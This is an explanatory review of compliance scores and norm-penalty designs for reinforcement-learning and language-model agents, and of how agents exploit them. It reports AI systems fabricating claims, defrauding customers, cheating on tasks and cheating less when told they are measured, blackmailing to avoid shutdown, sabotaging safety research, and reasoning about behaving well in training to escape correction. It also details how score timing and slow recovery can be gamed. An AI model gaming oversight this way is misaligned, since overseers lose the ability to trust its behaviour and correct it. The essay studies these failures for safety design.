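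Yang and colleagues tested whether language models acting as sellers could exploit a platform's tolerance for a small rate of complaints. They told the models that this tolerance existed but not what the limit was, and instructed them to make as many attractive claims as possible while staying just below the limit.

The language-model sellers went far over the limit. Between 47% and 77% of the attributes they added were false, so their reputations collapsed. Under CARP, they misled 24–35% of buyers, compared with 2.3% for a seller that gamed the score perfectly by staying exactly at the limit.

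The beta formula and another standard method contained these sellers about as well as CARP did, so CARP's special features do not explain the result. A method that penalised sellers only when accumulated complaints crossed a threshold did worse, letting them mislead 52–71% of buyers.

This is weak evidence that a deadband would be safe in training. The main markets lasted only five or six rounds, so sellers had little time to find an undisclosed limit by trial and error, whereas a learning agent can adjust its behaviour over thousands of episodes. Yang and colleagues also assume that the worst possible liar avoids all penalties, but a seller about to leave the market could do more damage by ignoring them.

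### Internalising an incentive

Yang and colleagues argue that a seller that lies when lying has no penalty, but holds back when lying reduces its sales, "has internalized the incentive". They contrast this with compliance, where a seller is honest because it was instructed to be.

Their results support a narrower claim, because lying also reduced sales in arm C and sellers there hardly changed. Fabrication dropped only with the SPARC note, which is itself an instruction. It explains why reputation fell and how to restore it, while the neutral note does neither. A fairer control would give sellers the SPARC note when lying did not reduce sales. If fabrication fell there too, the note's text alone could explain the drop.

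The sellers' stated reasons are inconclusive. Under the penalty with SPARC, 62–80% of their explanations linked a fall in reputation or sales to a claim they had added, but the note had just suggested that link. In another test, describing the incentive changed the sellers' explanations more than their behavior. Yang and colleagues told them in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. Sellers often gave the same kind of explanation, yet about half of the attributes they added were still false.

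The sellers fabricated freely in arms A and B, where false claims didn't affect their reputation. So even if they had internalised the incentive, they would not have internalised the norm against false claims. A seller that responds only to the incentive has no reason to be honest inside the deadband or when its buyers are unlikely to complain.

But the sellers in arms A and B had never lost any reputation, so their conduct doesn't show what sellers would do if a penalty had kept them honest for a long time and then stopped.

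### Buyers who ignore the record

Other experiments used newer models and found that reputation often did little because buyers failed to act on it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers in a market for expert services. As in a car repair shop, the customer doesn't know which service they need. An expert can sell a cheap treatment that doesn't fix a serious problem and charge for the expensive one.

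Each market had four experts and four consumers and lasted 16 rounds. In some markets, consumers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, so each expert could build a reputation with each consumer. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a serious problem, and includes results for human players from an earlier experiment.

| Experts | Without reputation | With reputation |
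|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

One sentence about the expert's objective changed how the expert behaved far more than reputation did. The consumers chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. When experts maximised their own payoff and consumers could recognise them, the four consumers earned about $55 in total, less than the $102 they could have earned by staying out of the market.

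Reputation might have had little effect even with better consumers, because everyone knew which round was the last. An expert has no reason to protect its reputation in that round, so consumers should expect fraud then regardless of how it behaved earlier. The expert therefore has no reason to be honest in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

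*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one fraudster controlled several seller accounts. When buyers' votes pushed an account's reputation below 0.3, the program replaced the account with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8. The researchers scripted this whitewashing, so the simulation doesn't show that a language model would choose it.

The buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations while those of fraudulent accounts fell to 0.4–0.5, but buyers did not use this difference systematically. Fraudulent accounts took less than 5% of revenue when they were three of the 12 sellers, and 10–17% when they were nine. With six fraudulent accounts, their share of revenue fell by about 30% when Gemini buyers were told to compare price, description and reputation before buying.

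Reward weighting doesn't depend on buyers, so the weak effect of reputation in these markets doesn't suggest that a compliance score would fail to influence an agent.

### Reading about a score and training on it

The sellers in arm C kept lying while their reputations fell, but training could change that. A language-model seller has to connect a fall in sales with something it wrote earlier, and then decide to write something different. Reinforcement learning doesn't require the agent to put this connection into words, but it would also reinforce any profitable way of exploiting the score.

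The models are also dated. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and all the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment are well behind the best ones available in December 2026. Newer models might find the edge of a deadband more easily, or they might cheat less, but nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with them.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the small language model Qwen3-8B to bargain when one side knows more than the other. The reward was the agent's own gain. Training made the agents more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and a separate penalty discouraged them from drifting far from the original model. A compliance score for such an agent would have to outweigh the extra gain from deception.

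## Following the score or holding the norm

If a compliance score works as intended, an agent follows every norm by the end of training. The agent may have internalised the norms, or it may follow them only because violations reduce its reward. The designer may not notice the difference until the agent works somewhere without a score.

### Why weighted reward may not teach a norm

Under reward weighting, a norm affects the agent's objective only through the reward the agent loses by violating it. That loss is small or zero when the agent would earn nothing while the score recovers, when the episode is about to end, or when the score is already 0.

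In these situations, training encourages a violation only if the agent gains from it. Suppose the delivery robot has made its only delivery and is heading home. If jumping a queue gains it nothing, its total reward is the same whether it jumps or waits, so its behaviour depends on what it has learned in other situations. If jumping the queue spares it a small penalty for getting home late, training encourages it to jump. A robot that had internalised the norm would wait in both cases.

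Because a HAVA agent sees its score, it can also learn to behave differently at each score. At α = 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.3 can deviate from the social norms by 66% of the tolerance and its score will recover as fast as if it had complied fully, whereas the same deviation at a score of 1 would cut the score to 0.34. An agent that gains by deviating would therefore do best to follow the norms less strictly at 0.3 than at 1, even in otherwise identical situations.

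Some evidence suggests that agents respond to how much reward a violation loses them. In the junction crossings that Varys and colleagues plot, the agent with α = 0.5 breaks the norms more often than the one with α = 0.1, which they attribute to faster forgiveness. But they trained the two agents separately. Each agent may have calculated what it could get away with, or formed habits that suited the penalties it met in training. To tell these two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the score of an agent that had already finished training.

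### Why it might teach one anyway

The argument so far concerns the policy that would earn the most reward, but training may produce a different one. AI safety researchers have debated since 2022 whether a trained agent pursues reward at all. On one view, reward mainly strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. For example, an examiner's approval may give a learner driver the habit of signalling at every turn. Twenty years later, the driver may still signal on empty roads but no longer be seeking that approval.

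Reward can't favour one policy over another if both receive the same amount in training. Suppose that violations never increase the agent's total reward on the training tasks. An agent that never steps on the lawn then receives the same reward as one that would step on it whenever doing so increased its total. Which of them training produces depends on what the network learns more easily. Avoiding the lawn requires only recognising grass, while exploiting the score also requires keeping track of the score, the steps left and the reward at stake. Training is therefore more likely, but not certain, to produce the agent that always avoids the lawn.

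Even if a violation would increase the agent's reward, training can't reinforce it until the agent tries it. Suppose an exploit takes three unusual actions in a row, the agent has one chance per episode, and it picks each of these actions by accident 1% of the time. Over 35,000 episodes, it has only about a 3% chance of ever completing the exploit. If the exploit takes only one such action, the agent will complete it by accident about 350 times.

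Many training methods also make the agent experiment less as training goes on. An early violation reliably increases the delivery robot's reward only after the robot has learned to comply for the rest of the trip, and by then it may hardly be experimenting.

How well this defence works depends on the training method. The view that reward shapes habits was originally about policy-gradient methods, which directly make rewarded actions more likely. Varys and colleagues instead trained their driving agent with deep Q-learning, so it does base its choices on future reward, normally picking the action with the highest estimated total of weighted reward. It may still comply near the end of an episode because its estimates are wrong, but more training could correct them and end the compliance.

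Critics of the habit view add that any method might produce a network that has itself learned to plan for reward. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. Language models are a special case because they are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons successfully about how to earn a reward, training can strengthen that reasoning.

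For a compliance score, this dispute matters less than whether the agent tried violations during training and whether those violations were rewarded. An agent can game a score without pursuing reward, because gaming can become a habit. A robot that has often jumped a queue at step 5 and then received its full reward will tend to jump the queue again, whether or not it represents the score as something to manage.

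### Agents that stop calculating

Researchers who simulate societies have studied internalisation for a related reason. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, point out that reciprocity and punishment work only if a group knows what its members did, and propose that people who have internalised norms keep cooperating when nobody is watching. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, describe internalisation as more efficient and more reliable than social control, and model how it could work inside an agent.

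In a later simulation built on this model, an agent at first weighs the risk of punishment against the gain from a violation. It stops weighing and complies automatically once it has reached the same decision ten times in a row and its neighbours' conduct suggests that the norm has the highest possible importance. The agent can later drop the norm if it loses all importance and a rival norm becomes more important.

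The simulation placed 50 agents in a market where they could share online services. The share of successful transactions rose with the number of agents that could internalise norms. The remaining agents used a simple form of Q-learning and learned only from their payoffs, including any punishments. They used other agents' services but never shared their own.

This supports the claim that internalised norms are useful to a group, but not the claim that reward can produce them, because the programmers built the switch from calculation to habit into the agents. It is also unclear what would cause such a switch in a neural network. The simulated agents save effort when they stop calculating, but an ordinary network does the same amount of calculation at every step, whether or not it complies.

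### How to test an agent

The table lists five ways to test whether an agent has internalised a norm, and how to read the results.

| Test | If compliance falls | If compliance holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the score in the policy's input | The agent was using the score to decide when to comply | The agent doesn't need the score, but may time violations by other cues |
| Hide the score | The agent relied on the score, or the missing input confused it | The agent can comply without reading its score |
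| Remove the monitor | Compliance depended on monitoring | The agent holds the norm, or hasn't detected the change |
| Change which actions the program scores | The score was sustaining the old norm | The old norm has become a habit, or the agent hasn't tried breaking it |
| Move the agent to new situations | The agent learned cues peculiar to training, or can't tell that the norm applies | The agent learned something that extends beyond its training cases |

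Most of these tests require the experimenter to stop training first, since an agent that is still learning would adapt to the new conditions. Once training stops, the reward no longer affects the agent's policy. Switching off the weighting alone therefore doesn't change the agent's behavior, so the experimenter has to change what the agent observes.

Holding the score at 1 can make a gaming agent look better than it is. Under HAVA, a violation usually loses the most reward when the score is full, so an agent that responds to the score may break the fewest norms at 1. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test at several levels. If the agent strays further from the social norms at a displayed score of 0.3 than at 1 in the same situations, it has learned to use the slack in the recovery formula. An agent that behaves the same at every level may still break norms in the last steps of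 an episode, because it can recognise those steps without a score.

Hiding the score is tricky because the network needs a number as input. A 0 would not hide it, since in training a 0 meant that the agent had just committed a serious violation. The experimenter could feed the network scores taken at random from earlier episodes, or train a second agent without the score. With either method, the experimenter should also check whether the agent gets worse at its task, because a car that speeds and also misses its turning may just be driving badly in general.

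Removing the monitor tests nothing if the agent can't perceive it. A HAVA agent perceives the scoring program only through the score in its input, so switching the program off would repeat one of the first two tests. To test the effect of monitoring separately, the experimenter could add a visible sign of it, such as a light that is on whenever the program is scoring. But if the light is always on in training, the agent never experiences it being off. If the light is sometimes off and violations then go unpenalised, training will teach the agent to break norms when it is off, and the test will have created the behaviour it was meant to detect.

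One way to avoid this is to let training continue with the score fixed at 1, so that violations no longer reduce the reward, and count how many episodes pass before compliance breaks down. The experimenter could compare that count with the count for a new agent that had never had a score. Almost any behaviour will eventually change if violations keep bringing reward, so how quickly compliance declines is more informative than whether it does.

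The same method works when the experimenter changes which actions the program scores. Suppose the program stops scoring steps on the lawn and starts scoring noise. An agent that still keeps off the lawn may have a firm habit, or may not have discovered that crossing is no longer penalised. To find out, the experimenter can force the agent across the lawn a few times, so that it experiences the higher reward, and then let it choose again. If the agent had kept off the lawn only because it hadn't tried crossing since the change, it will probably start to cross.

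### When a model knows someone is measuring

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran something close to the monitoring test on two of Anthropic's language models. Each model received a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. The sentence cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate went only from 57% to 53%.

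The newer model's good conduct depended partly on whether it had been told about the measurement. The older model's conduct was steadier, but it cheated in more than half of the runs either way, so the steadiness was not a sign that it held the norm more firmly. An experimenter therefore has to look at both how often an agent complies and how much that rate changes when the agent is told about the measurement.

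The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the wording change that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. The sentence may also have acted as a hint that the user wanted honest work.

Other results in the same post suggest that Fable 5.2 is better at avoiding traps than at avoiding cheating. On peralice's benchmark of traps, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task, and peralice had the impression that it takes advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

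Neither model had a compliance score, so these figures don't show what reward weighting would teach. But they do mean that a language-model agent might pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. An experimenter who wants to know how the agent behaves unmonitored has to make the situation look like ordinary work.

### Training that improves the test

The best evidence on new situations comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns of an engineer's affair and can blackmail the engineer to avoid being shut down.

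Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

Training on cases like the test improved results on it but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of the model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

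Training carried over better when the examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the AI giving thoughtful advice. These examples reduced misbehaviour in the original dilemmas as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of about 85 million. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in the broader audit.

Much of the effect came from the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour in the dilemmas rose from about 1% to 19%.

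The results are a warning against judging a compliance score by how well an agent behaves on the tasks it trained on. At the junction, Varys and colleagues tested their agent on the same kind of crossing it had practised 35,000 times. Like the less effective examples, a compliance score can show an agent which actions are acceptable, but it contains no reasons that the agent could apply elsewhere.

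The comparison is limited because most of these experiments trained models on written examples rather than with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning, but their setup had no running score whose recovery a model could exploit. They also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in tasks that encourage it. Those tasks would include any whose compliance score has loopholes that increase reward.

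Varied training may help a norm carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which users made harmful requests, and added more varied instructions, along with descriptions of tools the model never needed. Behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster, although the requests were unchanged. The equivalent for an agent with a compliance score would be to train it at many junctions, with different traffic and rewards, and keep some junctions for testing.

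Good behaviour can also depend on a cue that has nothing to do with the norm. In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the instructions gave it a name other than Claude.

### The same rewards, different lessons

What a model learns from training also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models first on documents about how the models should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on the documents used in the first stage.

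Two language-model agents trained with the same compliance score might likewise learn different lessons from it. One might learn that blocking a doorway is wrong because people need to get out, and the other that it is wrong when the score penalizes it. Their rewards could be identical until they met a situation where the two lessons led to different actions. This matters less for a small driving network that starts with no knowledge of norms, though such networks can also behave differently from one another outside training.

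In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research. When the instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. How the model interpreted the cheating seems to have mattered more than the rewards it earned.

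If this applies to compliance scores, a language model that learns to time its violations might also become more willing to deceive or evade oversight elsewhere. But the Anthropic model cheated on tests of its code rather than by managing a running score, and a small driving network has no general concept of cheating that it could apply to other tasks.

### Agents that reason about their own training

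The habit argument assumes that an agent tries things more or less blindly and that rewards then shape it. But some language models now reason about this process. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report examples they found while reviewing tests of GLM-5.3 for the safety lab Apollo Research. The model occasionally considered that training might reinforce what it was about to do. In some cases, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding.

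Nobody had prompted GLM-5.3 to think about this, and the tests did not mention training. Højmark and Newman's best guess, from reading many transcripts, is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning. The model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, avoid correction and pursue those goals afterwards.

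A model can also misjudge what earns reward. In an example from OpenAI, a model correctly recognises a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that following them will be rewarded. Late in reinforcement learning, some of OpenAI's models reasoned about tests and rewards so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was being tested. This makes the monitoring test harder to interpret, because its result depends on what the agent believes about the monitor.

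None of these models had a compliance score, and HAVA's driving agent has no information about its own training to reason with. But a language-model agent with a score could decide not to try a profitable violation because the reward would make it more likely to violate again. A norm the agent already held would then keep it from trying the exploit, and training would leave that norm intact. An agent with other aims could use the same foresight to comply in training and in every test it recognised, and it would score just as high.

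## Score designs that make gaming unprofitable

With enough training, an agent may find any exploit that increases its reward. A designer can try to find exploits before the agent does and fix them one at a time, or choose a score under which violations never increase the reward.

### The condition for deterrence

Suppose a violation at step t adds g(t) to the agent's total reward, and the lower score then takes away L(t). The violation doesn't pay if g(t) < L(t). Because the agent chooses when to violate, this has to hold at every step and at every score the agent can reach. A designer who can't foresee when each gain will arise needs a stricter condition:

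largest possible gain < smallest possible loss

Under HAVA, when rewards vary over time, so does the amount an agent loses by committing a violation. Suppose a violation can gain the agent up to 60 in reward, and the agent's task has quiet, normal and busy stretches, each longer than the score takes to recover. The table shows how much reward the agent loses after one serious violation in each stretch, without discounting.

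| Stretch | Reward per step | Loss at α = 0.1 | Loss at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.1 | 3.7 | 50 |
| Normal | 1 | 37 | 500 |
| Busy | 20 | 740 | 10,000 |

At α = 0.1, the loss exceeds 60 only in busy stretches. At α = 0, the slowest recovery HAVA allows, it exceeds 60 in normal stretches too, but an agent can still profit from a violation in quiet ones. Varys and colleagues suggest that future versions could tune α automatically, but that wouldn't solve the problem here because no value of α deters every violation.

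The loss may also be smallest when the score is already at 0. Suppose each violation adds 3 that the weighting doesn't cancel, and the agent earns 1 per step at α = 0.1. A single violation loses 37, far more than the 3 it gains. But n violations in a row lose only 36 + n, so a run of 19 gains 57 and loses 55, for a net gain of 2.

### What slower recovery costs

If recovery took longer than 60 steps, the delivery robot could no longer jump a queue early and still collect its full reward at step 60. But when the score recovers slowly, an agent that has just committed a violation loses little by committing another. At α = 0 and a reward of 1 per step, the first violation reduces the total reward by about 500, and another on the next step reduces it by only 1 more. The run of violations that each add 3 would now have to be about 250 long to make up for the loss, which is harder to arrange but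 still possible in a long task.

Slow recovery also works badly with a noisy score. Suppose the program wrongly flags an honest agent once every 100 steps. At α = 0, the score climbs only to about 0.1 before the next false alarm, and the agent keeps about 5% of its reward. A deliberate violation then loses the agent at most 2.5 in reward instead of 500, so the false alarms remove most of its reason to stay honest. A deadband like CARP's would prevent some false alarms but would also let small violations through.

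### Penalties that grow

A penalty that grows with each violation, as in AER, ends repeated cycles but doesn't prevent a single large violation. Resetting the penalty at the start of each episode would limit the harm to an agent that is still learning the norms, but would also allow one lightly penalized violation per episode.

The penalty can also grow over the course of training. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each constraint has a weight that rises as long as the policy violates it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right weight. If the agent takes a long time to discover the required behaviour, however, the weight can become so large that it destabilises learning. The paper's remedy is to make the weights of the task and all the constraints add up to 1:

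weight of constraint k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ))

Here zₖ rises while the policy violates constraint k, and a₀ is a fixed number for the task. With one constraint and zₖ equal to a₀, the task and the constraint each have a weight of 0.5. If zₖ is 3 above a₀, the constraint's weight is 0.95 and the task's is 0.05. The constraint can dominate learning, but its weight cannot exceed 1.

### Matching the loss to the gain

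The loss from a violation varies with its timing because HAVA measures recovery in steps. A designer could measure it in reward instead, by holding the score at 0 until the agent has given up a fixed amount. With that amount set at 90, the agent would lose about 90 whether the violation came in a busy stretch, where recovery would take about five steps, or in a quiet one, where it would take 900. If the amounts for several violations added up, the agent could no longer commit a run of them for a small loss.

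The amount could also depend on what was at stake, as in Basic Trunits. But the program would have to estimate how much the agent gained from each violation, which is easy for a second parcel and hard for a shortcut whose benefit comes much later. Further penalties also wouldn't deter an agent that already owed more than it could still earn in the episode.

The end of an episode needs separate treatment, such as keeping the task running until the score would have recovered. At the junction, another 45 steps would lengthen each episode by about 20%. The extension works only if the agent can earn reward during the extra steps, and a robot returning home empty may not be able to.

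Alternatively, the program could deduct the reward that the agent would have lost had the episode continued. With α = 0.1 and a reward of 1 per step, an agent that violates a norm with 20 steps left loses 19.6 of later reward instead of 36, so the program would deduct the other 16.4. For a violation on the last step, it would deduct the full 36. The agent would then never gain by breaking a norm to avoid a penalty of 20. But the designer would have to decide how much a step after the end is worth, and so would again be setting a penalty in units of task reward.

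An agent that can restart with a clean score may avoid all of these losses, unless the program penalizes restarts or keeps one score across episodes.

### Holding the reward until someone has checked

When checks are slow, the program can withhold reward until they are complete. In the earlier example, an agent whose score reacted 20 steps late could commit 20 violations for a net gain of 144. If the program held each reward for 20 steps and then weighted it by the correct score, the extra 200 from the violations would disappear.

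Deposits, like the warrants in the market of language-model sellers, work similarly. A deposit deters a violation if its size multiplied by the probability that a check catches the violation exceeds the gain.

Holding reward back can make learning harder, because the agent receives it long after the action that earned it. Discounting also makes the late reward worth less. In training, the program can often avoid both problems by storing the whole episode and assigning rewards to the original steps once the checks are done, but a shop or a deployed agent has to wait for its reward.

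### Checks that nobody can predict

Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, tested how the timing of checks affects cheating. Chile bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, each September. They worked with the country's fisheries agency to randomly vary how often inspectors visited street markets and how predictable the visits were. They also sent surveyors posing as shoppers to try to buy hake, because vendors had reason to lie in a survey.

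Many vendors adapted by hiding the hake and selling it on request, or by keeping it on ice and saying that it dated from August. Unpredictable visits substantially reduced real sales, but visits on a predictable schedule had little effect. More frequent visits backfired, apparently because they helped vendors learn the inspectors' routine.

A learning agent has far more chances to discover a routine than a fish vendor does, so the designer needs an inspection schedule without one. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes "memoryless" inspection plans, in which past inspections give no clue about when the next will come. It plans one inspection every five days on average and rejects any plan in which the gaps between inspections differ significantly from the memoryless exponential distribution. A rule against inspecting the same place twice in quick succession would make the schedule partly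 predictable, since a violation just after an inspection would be safe.

Reading the score at random times can restore the full deterrent without more frequent readings. When the program read HAVA's score every 60 steps, an agent at α = 0.1 could break the norm on the first 15 steps after each reading and lose nothing. The program could instead have a 1 in 60 chance of reading the score at each step, and use each reading until the next. An agent that earns 1 per step would then lose an average of 37 in reward for a violation, the same as if the program read the score at every step. The program is less likely to read any particular low score, but it applies each score it reads for 60 steps on average.

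The drawback is a noisier learning signal. About 47% of violations would escape every reading before the score recovered, and some of the others would lose the agent far more than 37, so it would need more episodes to learn that violations are unprofitable.

People who assess AI companies face the same choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a predictable schedule could give a company time to curate documents or influence how its staff behave. It considers unannounced spot checks as an option and points out that nuclear, drug and food inspectors already use them.

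### Hiding the score from the agent

An agent that can't see its compliance score can't choose to be careful when the score is 1 and careless when it is 0.3. It may still time its violations by other cues, such as the number of steps left. If it can remember its own violations, it may also be able to estimate its score.

Hiding the score from the agent can also keep it from learning that compliance raises its reward. Suppose a delivery earns 100 at a full score and almost nothing after a recent violation, and the agent has violated a norm before half of its deliveries. Without the score in its input, the agent can't tell the two cases apart when it reaches the door, so it learns to expect about 50 in both.

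This is a serious problem for basic Q-learning, which judges an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. If that situation looks the same after a violation as after compliance, its estimated value is the same too. The later loss then never counts against the violation, and only the lower reward on the violating step deters it. Methods that judge an action by everything the agent earns afterwards do capture the loss, but their estimates are noisier.

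If one network chooses actions and another estimates future reward during training, the designer can compromise by showing the score only to the estimator. The agent then learns how much reward it loses through violations, but it cannot adjust its actions to the current score.

*Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, by Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, studies a related problem. An agent was trained to choose the reputation rules for a simulated population. It couldn't see the members' strategies and had to infer them from a sample of their interactions. In preliminary results from 2026, larger samples helped the agent learn to sustain cooperation.

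### Filtering actions

A filter that blocks forbidden actions blocks them however much reward they would earn. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) compares such a filter with learned penalties in a tiny version of Pac-Man. Eating the ghost earned 200 points, but a norm forbade it. A program that reasons about norms either blocked forbidden actions during the test games or penalised them during training.

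| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.85 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.14 |
| Filter in test games | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned its strategy without the filter. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there, and has to turn back. An agent that has also learned from penalties can choose a permitted route from the start. HAVA's agent has a similar opportunity because its filter is active during training.

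A filter guarantees only that the agent won't take actions the program classifies as forbidden. Someone has to write the rules, and sometimes every available action breaks one of them. Neufeld's program then permits only the actions that break the rules least. Like HAVA's score, a filter also allows the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes.

### A penalty for each violation

A restraining bolt adds a separate reward or penalty for each rule. The original version rewarded agents for keeping the rules, which can teach them to waste time. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. A car technically keeps this rule whenever no pedestrians are there, so it can collect more rewards by prolonging its journey.

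Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give an example in which no size of compliance reward works. A merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market, and a norm forbids cutting wood. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward for each compliant step must exceed 103 to stop the merchant from cutting wood. But it must also be below 60, or the merchant earns more reward by staying in a dangerous area and collecting the reward for not cutting wood.

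They therefore introduced normative restraining bolts, which penalise each violation and give nothing for compliance. A small program tracks each norm, including norms with deadlines such as reaching the market before sunset, and the agent receives the program's state as part of its input. HAVA instead avoids stalling by multiplying the task reward by the score, so an agent gets nothing for compliance unless it also earns task reward.

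The agent receives the penalty on the step that completes the violation, and the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent will earn later. If the penalty exceeds the most the agent could gain from a violation, violations are unprofitable even when little reward lies ahead or on the last step. The tracker resets after each violation, so the agent is penalized again for the next one. In one test, the merchant had to pass through one dangerous area but could avoid another. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second.

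But the designer again has to choose the penalties, whereas Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) calculate them in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. They treat each norm as a separate objective and rank the norms by importance. An algorithm then finds the smallest penalties that make the best policy respect the ranking. They prove that any optimal policy under these penalties minimises violations of the most important norm first, then of the next, and so on, and only then pursues the task.

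In one test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding dangerous areas. The merchant crossed one dangerous area because it had no other way to arrive in time. It avoided a second, even though crossing it would have brought in more goods. Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, a designer can suspend a norm without retraining the agent.

The proof covers only optimal policies, which training may not reach. It also concerns a discounted count of violations, in which later ones matter less. At γ = 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as 0.7, so the optimal policy may commit them to avoid one violation now. Even for two norms on a small map, the calculation took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

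Ranking norms strictly can also make an agent useless. Given only the norm against dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that stays in the garage because its first priority is to avoid collisions and every trip carries some risk. They therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm if this prevents many violations of a lesser one.

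They also adapted restraining bolts to neural networks, for which the exact calculation isn't feasible, and tested them in a larger Pac-Man maze. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties and trained five policies with each. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a search could take about 2,500 core-hours. HAVA was meant to avoid this kind of search.

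With a norm against eating ghosts, one type of learner ate 0.009 ghosts per game instead of 3.7. It won more often, but its average score fell from 1,490 to 869. The search had settled on a penalty of 1,637 for eating a ghost worth 200 points. A penalty just over 200 might have been enough to stop a perfect planner from deliberately violating the norm. The larger penalty may have helped because it taught Pac-Man to stay away from ghosts it might have eaten by accident.

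Conflicting norms were harder to learn. When a more important norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, the same type of learner broke that norm in 41% of games and won only 18%, while another type broke it in 4% and won 82%. When the agent had to learn from images, training on the conflicting norms failed because the penalty for not eating a ghost came too long after the decisions that led to it. Neufeld and colleagues also warn that a program that misidentifies situations will penalize good conduct and miss bad conduct, which can slow learning and make the policy worse.

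### Designs against manipulations

In the table, laundering includes both shedding a bad record and faking a good one. None of the listed designs corrects a program that approves bad conduct by mistake.

| Design | Banking | Timing | Laundering | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower recovery | Makes repair take longer | Deters early violations, not late ones | No effect | False alarms cost more, and a fallen agent has little to lose |
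| Penalties that grow | Ends repeated cycles | Doesn't stop a single violation | Fails if a new identity resets them | Early mistakes weigh heavily |
| Loss matched to the gain | Deters it | Deters it while enough reward remains | No effect | Requires an estimate of each gain |
| Deposits and held rewards | Deter it if large enough | Deter violations before a late check | Limit the gain from a new identity | Reward may arrive late |
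| Cost of entry | No effect | No effect | Deters whitewashing | Honest newcomers pay too |
| Scoring past the end | No effect | Deters violations near the end | Stops resets if the score carries over | Longer episodes or a price for missing steps |
| Unpredictable checks | Prevent planned repair before a check | Deter violations between checks | No effect | Noisier learning |
| Hidden score | Makes it harder | Leaves other cues | No effect | Can hide the loss from the learner |
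| Action filter | Blocks recognised violations | Blocks recognised violations | Leaves no score to launder | Needs written rules and can hurt performance |
| Normative restraining bolts | Deter it if penalties exceed gains | Deter it if penalties exceed gains | Leave no score to launder | Penalties are costly to find |
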